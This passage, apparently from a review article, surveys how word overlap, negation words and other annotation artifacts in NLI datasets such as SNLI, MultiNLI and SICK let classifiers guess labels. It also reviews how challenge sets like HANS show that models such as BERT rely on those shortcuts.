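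The other possible explanation is a difference in tokenisation. McCoy and colleagues do not describe theirs, but their pair about accuracy and consistency has full overlap only if "Accuracy" matches "accuracy", so they must have ignored capital letters. The New York University script distinguishes them and should therefore find fewer fully contained hypotheses than McCoy and colleagues did. The only difference that can be identified therefore does not explain why the script found more.

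Still, other researchers' counts suggest that the result depends heavily on the counting method. Rajaee and colleagues found 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap in a subset of about 66,000 MultiNLI training pairs, which a simple word-averaging model had either never learned to label or had learned and then forgotten. That is three times the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found in the whole training set. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) reported 727 training pairs that resemble the non-entailed half of HANS. They describe these as high-overlap pairs, which might be a looser criterion than full overlap.

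A subset can't contain more exceptions than the whole, so the programs must have matched words differently. If McCoy and colleagues' method also missed two thirds of the entailments with full overlap, the true rate would be about 1.8%, well above 0.9%. This is only an illustration, because the method may have missed a different share of the entailments. None of these papers explains the discrepancy.

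Full overlap is therefore rare in MultiNLI, probably about 1% of pairs, and most pairs with it are entailments. The exact number of exceptions is uncertain, although the figure 261 is often repeated. Non-entailed pairs are far more common just below full overlap. In Rajaee and colleagues' subset, 6,350 non-entailed pairs had a containment of 0.8 or more, eight times as many as had full overlap. Writers often kept most of the premise's words when they wrote a neutral or false sentence, but they nearly always added at least one new word.

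### Datasets built in other ways

All the figures so far are for datasets in which workers saw a sentence and wrote three others to fit given labels. Datasets with hypotheses from other sources give an idea of how much overlap to expect without this writing task.

Sadat and Caragea (2022) took both sentences of each pair in *SciNLI* from published computational linguistics papers. They paired neighbouring sentences where the second began with a linking phrase, such as "In other words" for entailment or "In contrast" for a class they call contrasting, and then deleted the phrase. For neutral pairs, they combined sentences from different places in the same paper. The papers' writers were not trying to fit a label, so they had no reason to copy.

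Average containment is 30% in SciNLI, compared with 53% in SNLI and 65% in SICK, an older dataset with hypotheses generated automatically from captions and video descriptions. In *MSCINLI* (2024), Sadat and Caragea extended the method to 132,320 pairs from five more fields, including computer hardware and network research. Average containment was again 30%, and the fields differed by little more than one percentage point.

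A containment of about 30% is therefore possible without copying. Even the neutral pairs in SciNLI, which come from unconnected parts of a paper, average 23%. The other 23 points in SNLI may not all come from copying, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Scientific sentences average over 25 words and captions about 14, which affects how many words match by chance. Two captions for one photo also have to mention the same few people and objects. Entailment in SciNLI is looser too, because the second sentence may add detail to the first.

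Lai, Bisk and Hockenmaier deliberately reduced overlap in the Multiple Premise Entailment dataset (MPE), which they introduced in *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017). Each of its 10,000 items has four captions of one photo as premises. The hypothesis is a simplified version of either the fifth caption of that photo or a caption of an unrelated photo. Other people then judged the label, so again nobody wrote a sentence to fit a label.

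Lai and colleagues used two filters against trivial pairs. First, they simplified captions with a hierarchy that links each caption to shorter, more general versions, and they rejected any version that the same simplification rules could produce from a premise. This excludes most hypotheses that are just a premise with its modifiers removed. Second, ignoring stopwords, they kept only hypotheses with at most half of their words in any of the four premises. A hypothesis whose words all appear in a premise can't pass unless it contains only stopwords.

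By this measure the average overlap is 0.28 in MPE and 0.44 in SNLI. (Sadat and Caragea's higher figure for SNLI, 53%, probably includes stopwords.) MPE's overlap is lower even though its four premises together average 53 words and offer many more chances of a match than a single caption. Overlap is 0.26 higher for entailments than for contradictions in SNLI, but only 0.11 higher in MPE. So the cap removed near-copies but left part of the link between overlap and label.

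| Average or typical containment | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, without stopwords | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| MPE, without stopwords | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| SciNLI | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.31 (contrasting) |
| IndoNLI, students | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| IndoNLI, experts | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.71 |

Only the first two rows use the same rules for counting words, so the other rows are more useful for comparing labels within a dataset than for comparing datasets.

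The last two rows are from the Indonesian dataset of Mahendra and colleagues, who kept the MultiNLI writing task but used two groups of writers. The students were 27 computer science volunteers who wrote two hypotheses per label for each premise, and the experts were five of the researchers. The values in the table are 1 minus the published new-token rates, which are probably medians, since they match simple fractions such as 1/6 and 3/8. One word in six is new in a typical student-written entailment, compared with three in ten in a typical expert-written one.

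The experts' Jaccard overlap for entailments is also lower than the students', at 21.1 compared with 31.8, but their premises were longer, averaging 31 words rather than 20, and longer premises lower Jaccard overlap however the hypothesis is written. Judging roughly from the average lengths, premise length alone explains about half of the gap. The new-token rate is better evidence. Longer premises should reduce it, because they make chance word matches more likely, yet the experts' hypotheses contain more new words.

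The difference may come from the instructions rather than from expertise. Mahendra and colleagues asked the experts, but not the students, to cover various linguistic phenomena, such as idioms and reasoning about time, and to tag each pair accordingly. That request alone would discourage writing hypotheses by simply deleting words from the premise. The experts' entailments and contradictions also had nearly equal containment, while the students' entailments had clearly higher containment than their contradictions.

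The Basque data of Heredia and colleagues show a similar pattern. They translated an English test set of 7,500 pairs by machine and had professional translators correct the result. They also built a small native set from 207 sentences in recent Basque news, with one new hypothesis per label for each sentence. In the translated pairs, entailments have the highest overlap with their premises, with or without the corrections. The link between entailment and overlap evidently survives translation into a language with very different word endings. In the native set, entailments and contradictions overlap with their premises about equally, and neutral hypotheses overlap less.

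Heredia and colleagues published these results only as box plots, so the size of the change is hard to state. The cause is also uncertain. It could be the instructions, which told the native writers to be creative and avoid known artifacts, the use of news sentences, or the small sample of 207 pairs per label. The instructions seem the most likely cause, because the Indonesian experts' entailments stood out little under comparable guidance. Some of the usual pattern remains, since the native entailments are still the shortest hypotheses on average, at about 9 words compared with 10 for contradictions.

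Having annotators label automatically paired sentences instead of writing hypotheses does not reliably weaken the link between word overlap and label. When Vania and colleagues tried this, overlap was a stronger clue to the label than in the written pairs. Filtering can also leave part of the link in place. In the filtered pairs of *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, entailments still have the highest overlap.

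## How many labels could be guessed from surface clues alone?

A surface clue can be very reliable and still be of little use, because it may apply to hardly any pairs. Its reliability is how often the label it points to is right, and its coverage is the share of pairs it applies to. Suppose a program follows a clue wherever it applies and otherwise picks one of three equally common labels at random. If the coverage is k and the reliability is r, the clue raises accuracy above one third by

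k × (r − 1/3).

In SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues found full overlap in 8.8% of entailments and 0.2% of the pairs with each other label. A fully contained hypothesis is therefore an entailment in 8.8 out of 9.2 cases, or about 96% of the time. But only about 3.1% of all pairs are like this, so the rule "full overlap means entailment" adds just 1.9 percentage points and takes accuracy from 33.3% to 35.2%. (A program that answers "neutral" to all the other pairs gains 2.9 points, because neutral pairs are slightly more common once some entailments are out of the way.)

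For MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues' published counts give a reliability of 89% (2,158 out of 2,419). The rule is more reliable when the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise (95%) than when it skips or reorders words (82%). The count of exceptions may be too low, which would make the 89% too high. But the exact reliability hardly matters, because coverage is only 0.6%. The rule adds 0.3 points, and a perfectly reliable one would add 0.4.

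Including one-word edits makes little difference. Deletions and one-word edits together make up at most 4.1% of SNLI and 2.1% of MultiNLI. Even if every one of them gave its label away, they could add no more than 2.7 and 1.4 points to the one-third accuracy expected from guessing. ESIM, a 2017 neural network that matches up the words of the two sentences, scored 85.8% on SNLI and 74.1% on MultiNLI, which is 52 and 41 points above one third. Strict near-copies therefore cannot explain high benchmark scores, though training on them could still teach a model a bad habit.

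### Overlap as a matter of degree

Word overlap can be measured for every pair, not just those with full overlap. A classifier that uses the amount of overlap can therefore gain more accuracy than one that only checks for full overlap, even if the amount is a much less reliable clue.

Bowman and colleagues ran a similar test on SNLI. One of their classifiers used only the difference in length between the two sentences, several counts of shared words, and the BLEU score, a machine translation measure that counts shared runs of one to four words. It labelled 50.4% of the test pairs correctly, 17 points above one third. That gain is about nine times the gain from full overlap, although some of it must come from length. Accuracy on the training data was almost the same, at 49.4%, so overfitting did not lower the test score. Adding features for individual words and word pairs raised accuracy to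 78.2%.

Overlap works differently on SICK, the older dataset with automatically generated hypotheses. In *Illinois-LH*, Lai and Hockenmaier (2014) combine many clues in a system for SICK and also test some of them separately. Their overlap feature is the Jaccard overlap of the two sentences' lemmas after removing stopwords but keeping "no", "not" and "nor". Their negation feature records only whether either sentence contains "not", "no" or "nobody".

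| Accuracy on SICK trial data (%) | All pairs | Neutral | Entailment | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation alone | 61.0 | 85.4 | 0.0 | 86.4 |
| Word overlap alone | 65.0 | 82.9 | 63.8 | 0.0 |
| All features | 84.2 | 86.5 | 83.3 | 77.0 |

More than half of SICK is neutral, so a program that always answers "neutral" scores about 57%. Using word overlap adds about eight points but identifies no contradictions. In one of the paper's examples, SICK pairs "The man is stirring the sauce for the chicken" with the same sentence plus "not". Four of the five remaining lemmas match, so the overlap is 0.8, and the program doesn't guess "contradiction" because entailments are more common at that level. The accuracies in the table imply that only about 15% of the trial pairs are contradictions. Using negation instead finds most contradictions but no entailments.

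The score also depends on how one counts overlap. The organisers of the competition for which Lai and Hockenmaier built their system supplied their own overlap baseline, which scored 56.8% on the same data, no better than always answering "neutral".

Word overlap can be a strong clue to the label even when nobody has copied the premise. *FarsTail* (Amirkhani, AzariJafari et al., 2020) is a Persian dataset of 10,367 pairs built from multiple-choice questions in Iranian university exams. For an entailment, an annotator inserted the correct answer into the question and searched the web for a passage that implied the resulting sentence. For a contradiction, the annotator inserted a wrong answer and tried to vary the wording. The neutral hypothesis was a related sentence from elsewhere on the web.

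This procedure leaves large differences in overlap between labels. In the training set, average containment is 0.67 for entailments, 0.57 for contradictions and 0.40 for neutral pairs. Amirkhani and colleagues trained a simple classifier using only the cosine similarity of the two sentences' word counts, and it labelled 56.5% of the test pairs correctly. Always guessing the most common label would get 34% right. The classifier identified neutral pairs well but was close to random on contradictions, whose overlap lies between that of the other two labels. The best full model, a multilingual version of the pretrained language model BERT, reached 83.4%.

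Word overlap predicts labels much less well when the people who build a dataset try to prevent it from doing so. The research network PASCAL ran the first Recognizing Textual Entailment challenge (RTE-1) in 2005, with two labels, true and false, in equal numbers. According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the organisers steered annotators away from a high correlation between entailment and simple word overlap.

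The simplest program in Jijkoun and de Rijke's *Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2006) uses plain word overlap. It adds 1 for every hypothesis word that occurs in the premise, subtracts 1 for every word that doesn't, and divides the total by the length of the hypothesis, which gives 2c − 1, where c is the containment. They chose a threshold of 0.3 on the development data, so the program answers "true" when containment is at least 0.65. It scored 54.3% on the 800 test pairs, which they judged not significantly better than guessing.

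RTE-1 had seven groups of pairs, each modelled on a different application, and most of the limited success of guessing from word overlap came from one of them. In that group, called "comparable documents", annotators took sentences with shared wording from different news stories about the same event, and plain overlap scored 86.0%. When Jijkoun and de Rijke left this group out, even their best program, which also gave more weight to rare words and recognised similar ones, scored only 51.2%. Overlap can also give the wrong label within the group. In one false pair, a bust of Spencer Tracy "sold for $174,000" in one sentence and "made $180,447" in the other. Seven of the nine words in the hypothesis match, so the overlap rule labels the pair "true".

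The clue reversed at very high overlap. The organisers noticed afterwards that more of these RTE-1 pairs were false than true. A rule that is right 96% of the time on SNLI would have been wrong more often than right on them. The link between full overlap and entailment therefore depends on how people choose or write the sentences.

Edit distance gives similarly mixed results. Bowman and colleagues ran an existing edit-distance program on three datasets with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. It scored 71.9% on SNLI, where always answering "non-entailment" gives 66%. On SICK it scored 65.4%, below the 71% from always giving that answer. The program removed stopwords first, and if its list included "not", a SICK sentence and its negation would have looked identical. On RTE-3, a later and roughly balanced PASCAL dataset, it scored 61.9%.

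### Clues in the hypothesis alone

The hypothesis-only classifier that Gururangan and colleagues trained does better on SNLI than the word-free classifier that compares both sentences. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf text classifier that represents a sentence by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. MultiNLI has a "matched" test set with the same genres as the training data and a "mismatched" one with new genres.

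| | SNLI | MultiNLI, matched | MultiNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only (fastText) | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| Most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |

Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results, so the effect is not peculiar to fastText.

To find out which words give labels away, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word and label:

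PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ].

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. PMI is 0 for a word that is equally common under all three labels, while a word that occurs under only one of three equally common labels has a PMI of log 3 with that label, or 1.10 using natural logarithms.

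On its own, this formula gives the highest possible score to a word that occurs only once. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count, which makes the score favour words that are both reliable and reasonably frequent. A word that occurs 10 times, always in contradictions, then has counts of 110 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, and its PMI drops from 1.10 to about 0.06. A word that occurs 5,000 times, always in contradictions, still has a PMI of about 1.06.

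The highest-scoring words suggest how the writers worked. In SNLI, "instrument" points to entailment because a writer can safely use it in place of "guitar". Words such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite" point to neutral because they add a plausible detail. "Sleeping" points to contradiction because it rules out almost any activity in a photo, and "cat" probably does because Flickr30k has many dogs.

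In MultiNLI the strongest clues are negations. Amirkhani and colleagues counted 8,363 uses of "never" in its training hypotheses, 6,599 of them (79%) in contradictions. If each use is in a different hypothesis, the word covers 2.1% of the pairs, and guessing "contradiction" whenever it appears raises accuracy about one point above chance. "No" is slightly less reliable, at 76%, but twice as common, and adds about 1.8 points. Either word alone therefore raises accuracy more than full overlap with the premise, which adds 0.3 points.

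The 67% score comes from many narrow clues together. No single word comes close to explaining it, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the most telling words are not very frequent. In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) listed such clues by searching the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur at least 50 times and have the same label more than half the time. In SNLI, 96% of hypotheses with "in this picture" are entailments and 85% of those with "video games" are contradictions. A classifier given only the patterns in each hypothesis scored 64.4% on SNLI and 52.9% on both parts of MultiNLI, nearly as high as fastText. With single words instead of patterns, it scored 60.2% on SNLI.

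Length is a weaker clue than these phrases, but it is available for every hypothesis. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, which fits annotators' habit of adding a detail. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Guessing from length is therefore right about half the time for these long and short hypotheses, compared with a third by chance. The effect is smaller in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres differ so much.

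### Easy and hard pairs

Gururangan and colleagues called a test pair "easy" if their hypothesis-only classifier labelled it correctly and "hard" if it did not. They tested full models, which see both sentences, on each group. ESIM scored 92.6% on the easy SNLI pairs and 71.3% on the hard ones. On matched MultiNLI it scored 86.2% and 59.3%.

A model that relied only on the clues fastText had found would score 100% on the easy pairs and 0% on the hard ones. ESIM's scores are far from that, so it must have used the premise in many of the hard cases. The researchers emphasise that most of the models' success comes from easy pairs. These pairs account for about 72% of ESIM's correct answers, which is only slightly more than their 67% share of the SNLI test set.

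The 21-point gap is better evidence that the models benefit from clues in the hypothesis, though it probably overstates how much. Pairs with a wrong label tend to fall in the hard set, since a sensible guess about them counts as an error. The hard set may also contain more pairs that need difficult reasoning. Both would lower a model's score on the hard set even if it ignored the clues.

Better models narrowed the gap but did not close it. Liu and colleagues tested six models on the same hard SNLI pairs. Their version of ESIM scored 87.6% on the full test set and 75.2% on the hard pairs, a drop of about twelve points. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019, scored 91.7% and 82.7%, a drop of nine points.

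Liu and colleagues also made a stricter hard set of 327 SNLI test pairs in which every strong pattern in the hypothesis points to the wrong label. One hypothesis is "A gentleman with no chest hair, wrangles his way through a toilet seat." The premise describes a bare-chested man doing this, so the label is entailment. But in the training data, "no" usually appears with the contradiction label and "his way" usually appears with neutral. RoBERTa scored 75.8% on these pairs, compared with 98.9% on pairs whose patterns all point to the right label.

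### Passing one check and failing another

MultiNLI has fewer trivial edits than SNLI, but a program that sees only its hypotheses still beats always guessing the most common label by 17 to 19 points. Workers who write a new sentence instead of copying the premise can still fall into using "never" whenever they need a false statement, which helps a program guess the label.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran a similar test on ten datasets, giving only the hypothesis to a neural network that normally encodes both sentences. They grouped the datasets by origin. In "elicited" datasets, people wrote hypotheses to fit a label; in "judged" ones, people labelled pairs that a program had put together; and in "recast" ones, a program converted data from another task. The figures below are for the test sets, except MultiNLI's,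 which are for the matched development set.

| Dataset | Origin | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 69.0% | 34.3% | 34.7 |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 55.5% | 35.5% | 20.1 |
| SPR (properties of participants in events) | recast | 86.6% | 65.4% | 21.1 |
| SciTail (school science) | judged | 66.6% | 60.0% | 6.5 |
| JOCI (common sense) | judged | 62.6% | 57.3% | 5.4 |
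| FN+ (replaced words) | recast | 61.1% | 57.5% | 3.6 |
| DPR (pronouns) | recast | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| ADD-1 (added or removed adjectives) | judged | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0 |
| SICK | judged | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0 |
| MPE | judged | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0 |

The classifier did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets, but not always for the same reason. SPR contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and anyone can tell which is true without a premise, from knowledge of the world rather than traces of how annotators worked. In FN+, a program made many of the false hypotheses by replacing a word with an unsuitable one, which often made them ungrammatical. In a sample of 200 FN+ hypotheses, Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of those the classifier had correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those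 it had correctly labelled as not entailed.

DPR consists of near-copies, yet the hypothesis-only classifier guessed its labels no better than chance. Each hypothesis repeats its premise with one pronoun replaced. For example, "People raise dogs because they are obedient" becomes "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient." Correct and incorrect replacements both leave nearly all of the premise in place, so high overlap doesn't point to either label. A count of trivial edits would still make the whole dataset look flawed.

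SICK shows the opposite pattern to MultiNLI. The hypothesis-only classifier gains nothing on it, but overlap and negation predict many of its labels once both sentences are available. On the four datasets without a gain, including SICK, the classifier gave every pair the most common label. Since a negation in either sentence is a good sign of contradiction in SICK, the hypotheses alone probably contain part of that clue. A network with only 4,500 training pairs may have failed to learn it, so the lack of a gain doesn't rule out clues in the hypotheses.

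SNLI fails both checks, and its two kinds of clue can be compared on one scale. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measure how much a given input helps a given model to predict the label. They train the model once with the input and once with an empty text. For each test pair they then calculate

log₂ (probability of the correct label with the input) − log₂ (probability without it)

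and take the average. If the input raises the probability from one third to two thirds, it is worth one bit. With three equally common labels, the most an input can be worth is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

| Bits of usable information in SNLI, for BERT | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Both sentences, words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
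| Hypothesis only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| Only the words the sentences share | 0.415 | 0.177 | 0.298 |
| Premise only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

Averaged over the labels, the hypothesis alone provides about 48% of the information in the full pair, and the shared words provide about 25%. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, repeated the shared-word measurement with T5 and got 0.289 of 0.969 bits, or 30%. The percentages for the two clues can't be added, because every shared word is also in the hypothesis. The shared-word measurement also isn't quite the same as containment, because BERT's input showed which words matched, which may be a clue in itself, but not how many hypothesis words had no match.

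Amirkhani and colleagues also trained a hypothesis-only classifier on FarsTail. It scored 55.3%, almost the same as the 56.5% of the classifier that saw only the similarity score. Both were right on 497 of the 1,564 test pairs, or 32%, which is close to the 31% (0.553 × 0.565) expected if their successes were unrelated. Whether a pair is easy for one classifier is therefore almost unrelated to whether it is easy for the other. At least one of the two was right on 80% of the pairs, compared with the 56% expected from two classifiers guessing at random.

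Amirkhani and colleagues then tested four full models on the easy and hard pairs for each clue. Three of them did worse on the pairs that were hard for the similarity classifier than on those that were hard for the hypothesis-only classifier. Multilingual BERT, for example, scored 75.0% on the first set and 78.1% on the second. They conclude that the models exploit overlap more than patterns in the hypothesis. But the similarity classifier failed most often on contradictions, so its hard set has an unusually large share of them. Contradictions were also the most difficult label for all the leading models, so the lower scores may reflect that difficulty as much as any reliance on overlap.

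## Do models trained on this data assume that a near-copy is entailed?

Ordinary test pairs cannot show whether a model uses the link between overlap and label, because a shortcut learned in training usually works on them too. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers therefore built test pairs on which the shortcut fails and used them to test neural networks of the time that had been trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. Some of these models were trained from scratch, while others, such as BERT, were first trained to predict words in a large body of text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on inference pairs.

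Training reduces a model's errors on the training pairs, so it does little to discourage a rule that is nearly always right on them. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues found about eight full-overlap pairs labeled entailment for every one that was not. Even the exceptions may not discourage a model from learning that full overlap means entailment. About half of them drop a negation, and a model can handle these with a separate rule that a dropped negation means contradiction. By this count, only about one training pair in 3,000 breaks both rules.

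### How HANS works

McCoy and colleagues designed HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three heuristics, from broad to narrow. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words, in any order. The subsequence heuristic limits this to hypotheses that are unbroken stretches of the premise, and the constituent heuristic limits it to those that are complete grammatical units of the premise, such as clauses.

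| Heuristic | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The banker near the judge saw the actor" / "The banker saw the actor" | "The judge called the lawyer" / "The lawyer called the judge" |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" / "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The judges heard the actors resigned" / "The judges heard the actors" |
| Constituent | "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" / "The judges shouted" | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" / "The actor slept" |

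Each heuristic has ten templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns and verbs. The heuristic is right on the pairs from five of them and wrong on the pairs from the other five. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each template, so the heuristics are wrong on half of the 30,000 pairs in HANS. The groups of pairs for different heuristics do not overlap. For example, a hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is never an unbroken stretch of its premise.

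McCoy and colleagues also tried to rule out other reasons for a low score. They chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly, as in "The lawyer called the judge", so that absurd sentences wouldn't cause a model's errors. Some templates depend on verbs such as "heard", which can take either an object or a clause. For these, they used only verbs that appear in each construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data.

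HANS merges neutral and contradiction into non-entailment because the choice between them is often unclear. If "The judge helped the actor" is true, the actor may have helped the judge too, which would make "The actor helped the judge" neutral. But a reader would usually take the first sentence to imply that the help went only one way, which would make the second a contradiction.

### What the models of 2019 did

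McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI. Decomposable Attention (DA) matches words across the two sentences and ignores their order. ESIM reads the words in order, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. BERT was among the best models available.

| Accuracy (%) | DA | ESIM | SPINN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI test set | 72 | 77 | 67 | 84 |
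| HANS, entailed: lexical overlap | 99 | 98 | 96 | 95 |
| HANS, entailed: subsequence | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 |
| HANS, entailed: constituent | 97 | 99 | 93 | 98 |
| HANS, not entailed: lexical overlap | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| HANS, not entailed: subsequence | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| HANS, not entailed: constituent | 3 | 1 | 11 | 16 |

Random guessing would score about 50% in every HANS row. The models scored far below that on the non-entailed pairs because they answered "entailment" almost every time, as a model relying on the heuristics would. Averaged over all six groups, BERT scored about 55%, only slightly better than a program that always answers "entailment".

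BERT's few successes were uneven. It scored 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, but 39% on conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor". Part of that 39% probably doesn't reflect understanding, because BERT also wrongly rejected 23% of the entailed conjunctions. With conditional sentences, it recognised about half the time that the clause after a word like "if" or "unless" need not be true, but it never recognised this for the main clause.

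HANS is largely a test of near-copies. Judging by the example that McCoy and colleagues print for each template, 11 of the 15 rule-breaking templates produce hypotheses that can be made just by deleting words from the premise. These include all the subsequence and constituent templates, as well as the passives. For example, deleting "were" and "by" from "The senators were helped by the managers" gives "The senators helped the managers". BERT's average accuracy was about 9% on these 11 templates and about 20% on the other four.

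People found HANS harder than MultiNLI but did not make the same mistakes as the models. Mechanical Turk workers scored 76%, and three linguists unfamiliar with the project scored 97%. The workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were not simply judging a hypothesis to be entailed whenever it reused the premise's words.

However, these figures include only careful workers. McCoy and colleagues mixed in ten very easy questions, half with a hypothesis identical to the premise and half with a simple negation of it. They discarded the 105 of 200 participants who missed at least one. These participants had spent an average of 4.2 seconds per pair, less than half as long as the others. Some of them may have been using a shortcut much like the models'.

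### Other tests of overlap and word order

*Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018), one of several forerunners of HANS, used comparisons to isolate word order. One premise is "The woman is more cheerful than the man". Repeating it as the hypothesis gives an entailment, and swapping the woman and the man gives a contradiction with exactly the same words. A program that ignores word order must give both hypotheses the same label, so it can't get more than half of them right.

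The InferSent network turns each sentence into a list of numbers and passes both lists to a classifier. After training on SNLI, it scored 84.8% on the SNLI test set but 50.4% on these comparisons, where it mostly answered "entailment". Two further versions of the comparisons also replaced "more" with "less" or added "not" in the hypotheses. InferSent scored 50.4% on the first and 45.2% on the second, mostly answering "contradiction".

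The overlap heuristic therefore explains only the errors on pairs with identical words. The other errors fit different regularities in SNLI, where 61% of pairs with antonyms and 58% of pairs with a negation are contradictions. Dasgupta and colleagues also ranked SNLI pairs by the number of shared words divided by the total number of words. Of the top 1,000 pairs, 51% are entailments, 41% neutral and 8.5% contradictions. By this measure, high overlap is stronger evidence against contradiction than for entailment.

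HANS and the comparisons both have the weakness of using short, artificial sentences. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) found the same behaviour with sentences modelled on MultiNLI premises, some of them more than 25 words long. In one example, the premise says that some allies have promised to lend Italy some of their land. Deleting "Italy" gives an entailed hypothesis, but deleting "some of their land" changes the meaning to a promise to lend Italy itself. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, correctly labelled 99.9% of the entailed hypotheses and 2.3% of the contradictory ones.

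Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of low word overlap in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They had examined 100 mistakes by one of the best MultiNLI models and attributed 29% to overlap. These included wrong "entailment" predictions when overlap was high and wrong "neutral" predictions when it was low. For the test, they added "and true is true" to every hypothesis in the development set, which lowers the overlap without changing the correct label. If six of a hypothesis's eight words occur in the premise, for example, containment drops from 0.75 to 0.5.

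With the added phrase, the six models' accuracy fell from between 64% and 74% to between 47% and 58%. On the original pairs, wrong "neutral" answers made up roughly a third of each model's errors. With the phrase added, they made up at least 74% of the errors for five of the six models.

This test holds the meaning fixed, but it isolates overlap less cleanly than the comparisons isolate word order. The added phrase is an odd thing to say, and it also makes the hypothesis longer. Long hypotheses in crowdsourced data are more often neutral. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) tried a classifier with features for Jaccard overlap and negation words. Its performance did not drop much on the altered pairs, so they concluded that the added phrases may affect models in some other way. When Naik and colleagues added "and false is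 not true" instead, wrong "neutral" answers again increased but wrong "contradiction" answers did not, which suggests that the extra words mattered more than the negation.

In another test with high word overlap, Naik and colleagues replaced one word of a sentence with an antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story", and labelled every pair a contradiction. The models scored between 4% and 36%, and about 87% of their errors were "entailment" answers. Human checkers agreed on contradiction for only 86 of 100 sampled pairs, so some of the labels are doubtful, but far too few to explain such low scores.

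### Is the data or the architecture to blame?

A model might fail these tests because its architecture can't represent the difference between the sentences, or because it could fit the training data without using that difference. A common way to find out is to add training examples that depend on the difference and test the model again.

Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018), in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction*, found both kinds of failure in one experiment. They put entailed SNLI hypotheses into the passive and reversed the roles, so that "A woman is using a large umbrella" became "A woman is being used by a large umbrella". Three models trained on SNLI labelled between 1% and 5% of these reversals correctly. After retraining with such examples, ESIM and a pretrained network scored 98% and 99%. DA reached only 50% because, by design, its output does not depend on word order.

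The near-perfect scores exaggerate what ESIM and the pretrained network learned. Many of the reversed sentences are absurd, and a classifier trained on only the hypotheses labelled 96% correctly. Kim and colleagues therefore also swapped people's names in claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, which usually leaves a plausible sentence. On these claims, retraining raised ESIM's accuracy from 3% to 62% and the pretrained network's from 0% to 75%. The improvement is still large, but the test had only 69 pairs.

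McCoy and colleagues ran a similar experiment with HANS. They enlarged MultiNLI by about 8% with 30,000 new pairs from the HANS templates and retrained their four models. BERT then scored 100% in all six groups, ESIM at least 99% and SPINN at least 90%. DA reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. On the MultiNLI test set, BERT and ESIM did slightly better than before, while DA lost six points and SPINN lost three.

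So the architectures of BERT, ESIM and SPINN did not prevent them from succeeding. BERT's good results in earlier tests of subject-verb agreement had already provided some evidence that it could tell subjects from objects. But a model could also score 100% by memorising which templates go with which label. To check this, McCoy and colleagues retrained the models five more times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those six.

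The results for BERT were mixed:

- It scored 100% on subject-object swaps without having trained on any, compared with 0% before.
- It also did well on sentences beginning with adverbs, scoring 84% when the adverb was one like "probably", which leaves the claim open, and 96% when it was one like "certainly".
- When the researchers left out clauses introduced by words such as "unless" and "because", BERT treated nearly all of them as not entailed. It scored 100% on "unless" cases and 3% on "because" cases.
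- It scored 0% on entailed passives when the training data included only non-entailed ones, and 0% on non-entailed passives when the data included only entailed ones.

Before the extra training, BERT had labelled every entailed passive correctly. It seems to have replaced one shortcut with another, now assuming that passive premises always have the label they had in training. The extra pairs also helped somewhat with Dasgupta and colleagues' comparisons, which use different words from HANS and a construction absent from it. BERT's accuracy on contradictory pairs rose from 28% to 73% when the sentences were short, but only from 26% to 33% when they were long, perhaps because most HANS sentences are short.

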